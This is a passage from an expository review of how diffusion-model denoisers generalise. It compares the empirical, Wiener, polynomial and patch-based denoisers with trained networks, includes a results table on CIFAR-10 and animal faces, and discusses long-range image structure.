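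The same example shows how much smoothing a sampler needs. At very low noise, the empirical denoiser returns −1 for negative inputs and +1 for positive ones. Averaging this function over a window that extends a distance $w$ to each side gives an output of $y/w$ near the middle. With $s = -\ln\sigma$ as before, the sampling equation there becomes

$$\frac{dy}{ds} = \Big(\frac{1}{w} - 1\Big)\, y .$$

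If $w$ stays below 1, paths move away from the middle and still end at a training point. If $w$ approaches 1 quickly enough as the noise falls, they stop in between. Slight smoothing therefore just delays copying. Samples fill the gap only if the window reaches from the middle to the training points.

On a line, the values between two examples are plausible new data, but an average of two unrelated photographs looks like a double exposure. Smoothing therefore helps with photographs only if the training set contains close neighbours, which a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images does not. In the comparison by Niedoba and colleagues, Scarvelis and colleagues' smoothed denoiser had a lower similarity to the network's samples (0.23) than the empirical denoiser did (0.34). This result is evidence against only one way of smoothing whole-image weights. Patch denoisers are also smoother than the empirical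 denoiser in some respects, since a change in one corner of the image no longer affects the weights everywhere.

### Linear denoisers and adaptive bases

The Wiener filter uses only the mean and covariance of the training examples. Two halves of a large dataset have nearly the same mean and covariance, so linear denoisers fitted to each half give nearly the same images. Levine and Weiss report that Wang and Vastola showed in 2024 that most diffusion models behave almost like a linear denoiser at high noise. At these noise levels, the network mainly needs to estimate broad features such as layout and colour, for which pairwise correlations are informative.

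At lower noise, the linear approximation leaves out too much. Sampling with a linear denoiser always gives a Gaussian distribution, as in the kernel models of Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues. Levine and Weiss construct two datasets in the plane with the same mean and covariance, one with two clusters and one with three. A linear denoiser generates the same single cloud for both. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) proves that if a linear denoiser is also convolutional and treats opposite edges as neighbours, it can model only data with the same statistics at every position. Such a denoiser could not learn that eyes belong in the upper half of a face.

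Levine and Weiss also examine polynomial denoisers, which are more flexible than linear ones. A denoiser of degree $k$ depends only on the first $2k$ moments of the data (averages of products of up to $2k$ pixel values), and a linear denoiser is the case $k = 1$. On 1,000 faces, a polynomial denoiser of degree 27 generated both copies of training images and new images. Making a denoiser nonlinear therefore allows it to represent more structure, but also to store training examples.

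Kadkhodaie and colleagues found a different connection with linear filters. Since their networks have no additive constants,

$$D(y) = J(y)\, y,$$

where $J(y)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. If that matrix is approximately symmetric, the network expresses the noisy image in the basis of its eigenvectors, multiplies each component by the corresponding eigenvalue and adds the results. The Wiener filter does the same with one fixed basis for all images at a given noise level, whereas the network's basis changes with the image.

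Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that the patterns in these bases oscillate along contours and across uniform regions, and they call the bases geometry-adaptive harmonic bases. Such a basis can remove noise on both sides of an edge without blurring the edge, which a fixed filter cannot do. For a class of images whose best basis is known to have this form, the networks' error was close to the smallest possible. This is more direct evidence that the networks are close to the ideal denoiser than agreement between two networks is. But networks also used harmonic bases for simple images on low-dimensional surfaces, where other bases would have worked better. The theory therefore predicts good results for images made of smooth regions and contours, and worse results for other kinds of data. It cannot predict individual images without a trained network, because the basis comes from the network.

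### Comparing the formulas with a trained network

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, tested the competing formulas together. They started each denoiser from the same 1,000 samples of noise and compared the final images with those of a trained U-Net. The last row of the table uses a second U-Net of a different design:

| Denoiser | $r^2$, CIFAR-10 | Squared error × 100, CIFAR-10 | $r^2$, animal faces | Squared error × 100, animal faces |
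|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical denoiser | −0.14 | 17.90 | −0.23 | 22.06 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 5.45 | 0.68 | 6.28 |
| Kamb and Ganguli, same location | 0.58 | 7.17 | 0.60 | 6.97 |
| Kamb and Ganguli, any location | 0.66 | 6.10 | – | – |
| Niedoba and colleagues, flexible patches | 0.67 | 4.18 | 0.58 | 5.65 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.69 | 4.32 | 0.38 | 6.91 |
| Tuned patches with added images | 0.76 | 3.70 | 0.67 | 5.22 |
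| Second network | 0.93 | 1.51 | 0.85 | 2.53 |

The Wiener filter has a higher $r^2$ than every earlier patch formula on both datasets, although it can generate only Gaussian samples. The flexible patches do better on squared error, so the ranking of the two approaches depends on the measure. Neither measure reflects whether an image contains a recognisable object.

Lukoianov and colleagues' formula combines the two approaches by using the Wiener filter to decide which pixels belong to each patch and then applying the patch denoiser. They reported the best results of any formula up to then, including on animal faces, but the formula did poorly on animal faces in this comparison. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood re-implemented all the methods, and differences in implementation may explain part of the disagreement.

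Their own version replaces hard-edged patches with gradual weights, so nearby pixels can count for more than distant ones. They fitted these weights to a trained network and enlarged the training set with images from a diffusion model. The improvement shows that hard edges lose some accuracy, but the predictions now depend on a trained network. Adding shifted copies of the training images helped at low noise and could hurt at higher noise, where the patches are large. This suggests that equivariance is a good description of how networks treat fine texture but not of how they arrange a whole picture.

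All the formulas remain far from the second network, partly because of attention. Kamb and Ganguli's formula reached a median $r^2$ of at least 0.89 for purely convolutional networks, but only 0.77 for a CIFAR-10 U-Net with attention layers. In many cases, that U-Net appeared to have cut a coherent object out of the patchwork the formula predicted and smoothed the background.

### Structure across the whole image

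Long-range structure is difficult for any strictly local denoiser to generate. *Sampling, Diffusions, and Stochastic Localization* (2023) gives an example in which every pair of coordinates has the same positive correlation, as if a random overall brightness were added to independent pixels. A linear convolutional denoiser with a fixed window cannot generate this correlation between distant coordinates, however much data it receives. The patch formulas partly avoid this problem by using large patches at high noise, when the sampler determines the overall brightness and layout.

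Larger patches at high noise may still not be enough. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) divides sampling into an early phase, when the image is essentially noise, and a late phase, when it has its main structure. Local denoisers can work within each phase but must fail in a narrow transition between them, when a pixel needs information from far away. A patch large enough to supply that information may exceed the critical size and lead to copying. Experiments located the transition for handwritten digits.

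A network can also use distant pixels in less detail. The threshold of Hunt and colleagues applies to any limited information about the image, not just to patches, so a network could denoise each pixel using a detailed view of its surroundings and a coarse summary of the rest, as long as the total information stayed below $\ln n$. *How Do DiTs Denoise* (2026) describes local denoising in diffusion transformers in similar terms, with one component that gathers information from other patches and another that predicts the clean patch from the result. In this description, the existing patch formulas gather information with a fixed linear rule, while a trained network can learn what to gather. This might explain how it generates coherent objects late in training without copying them. No existing formula predicts those later images with comparable accuracy.
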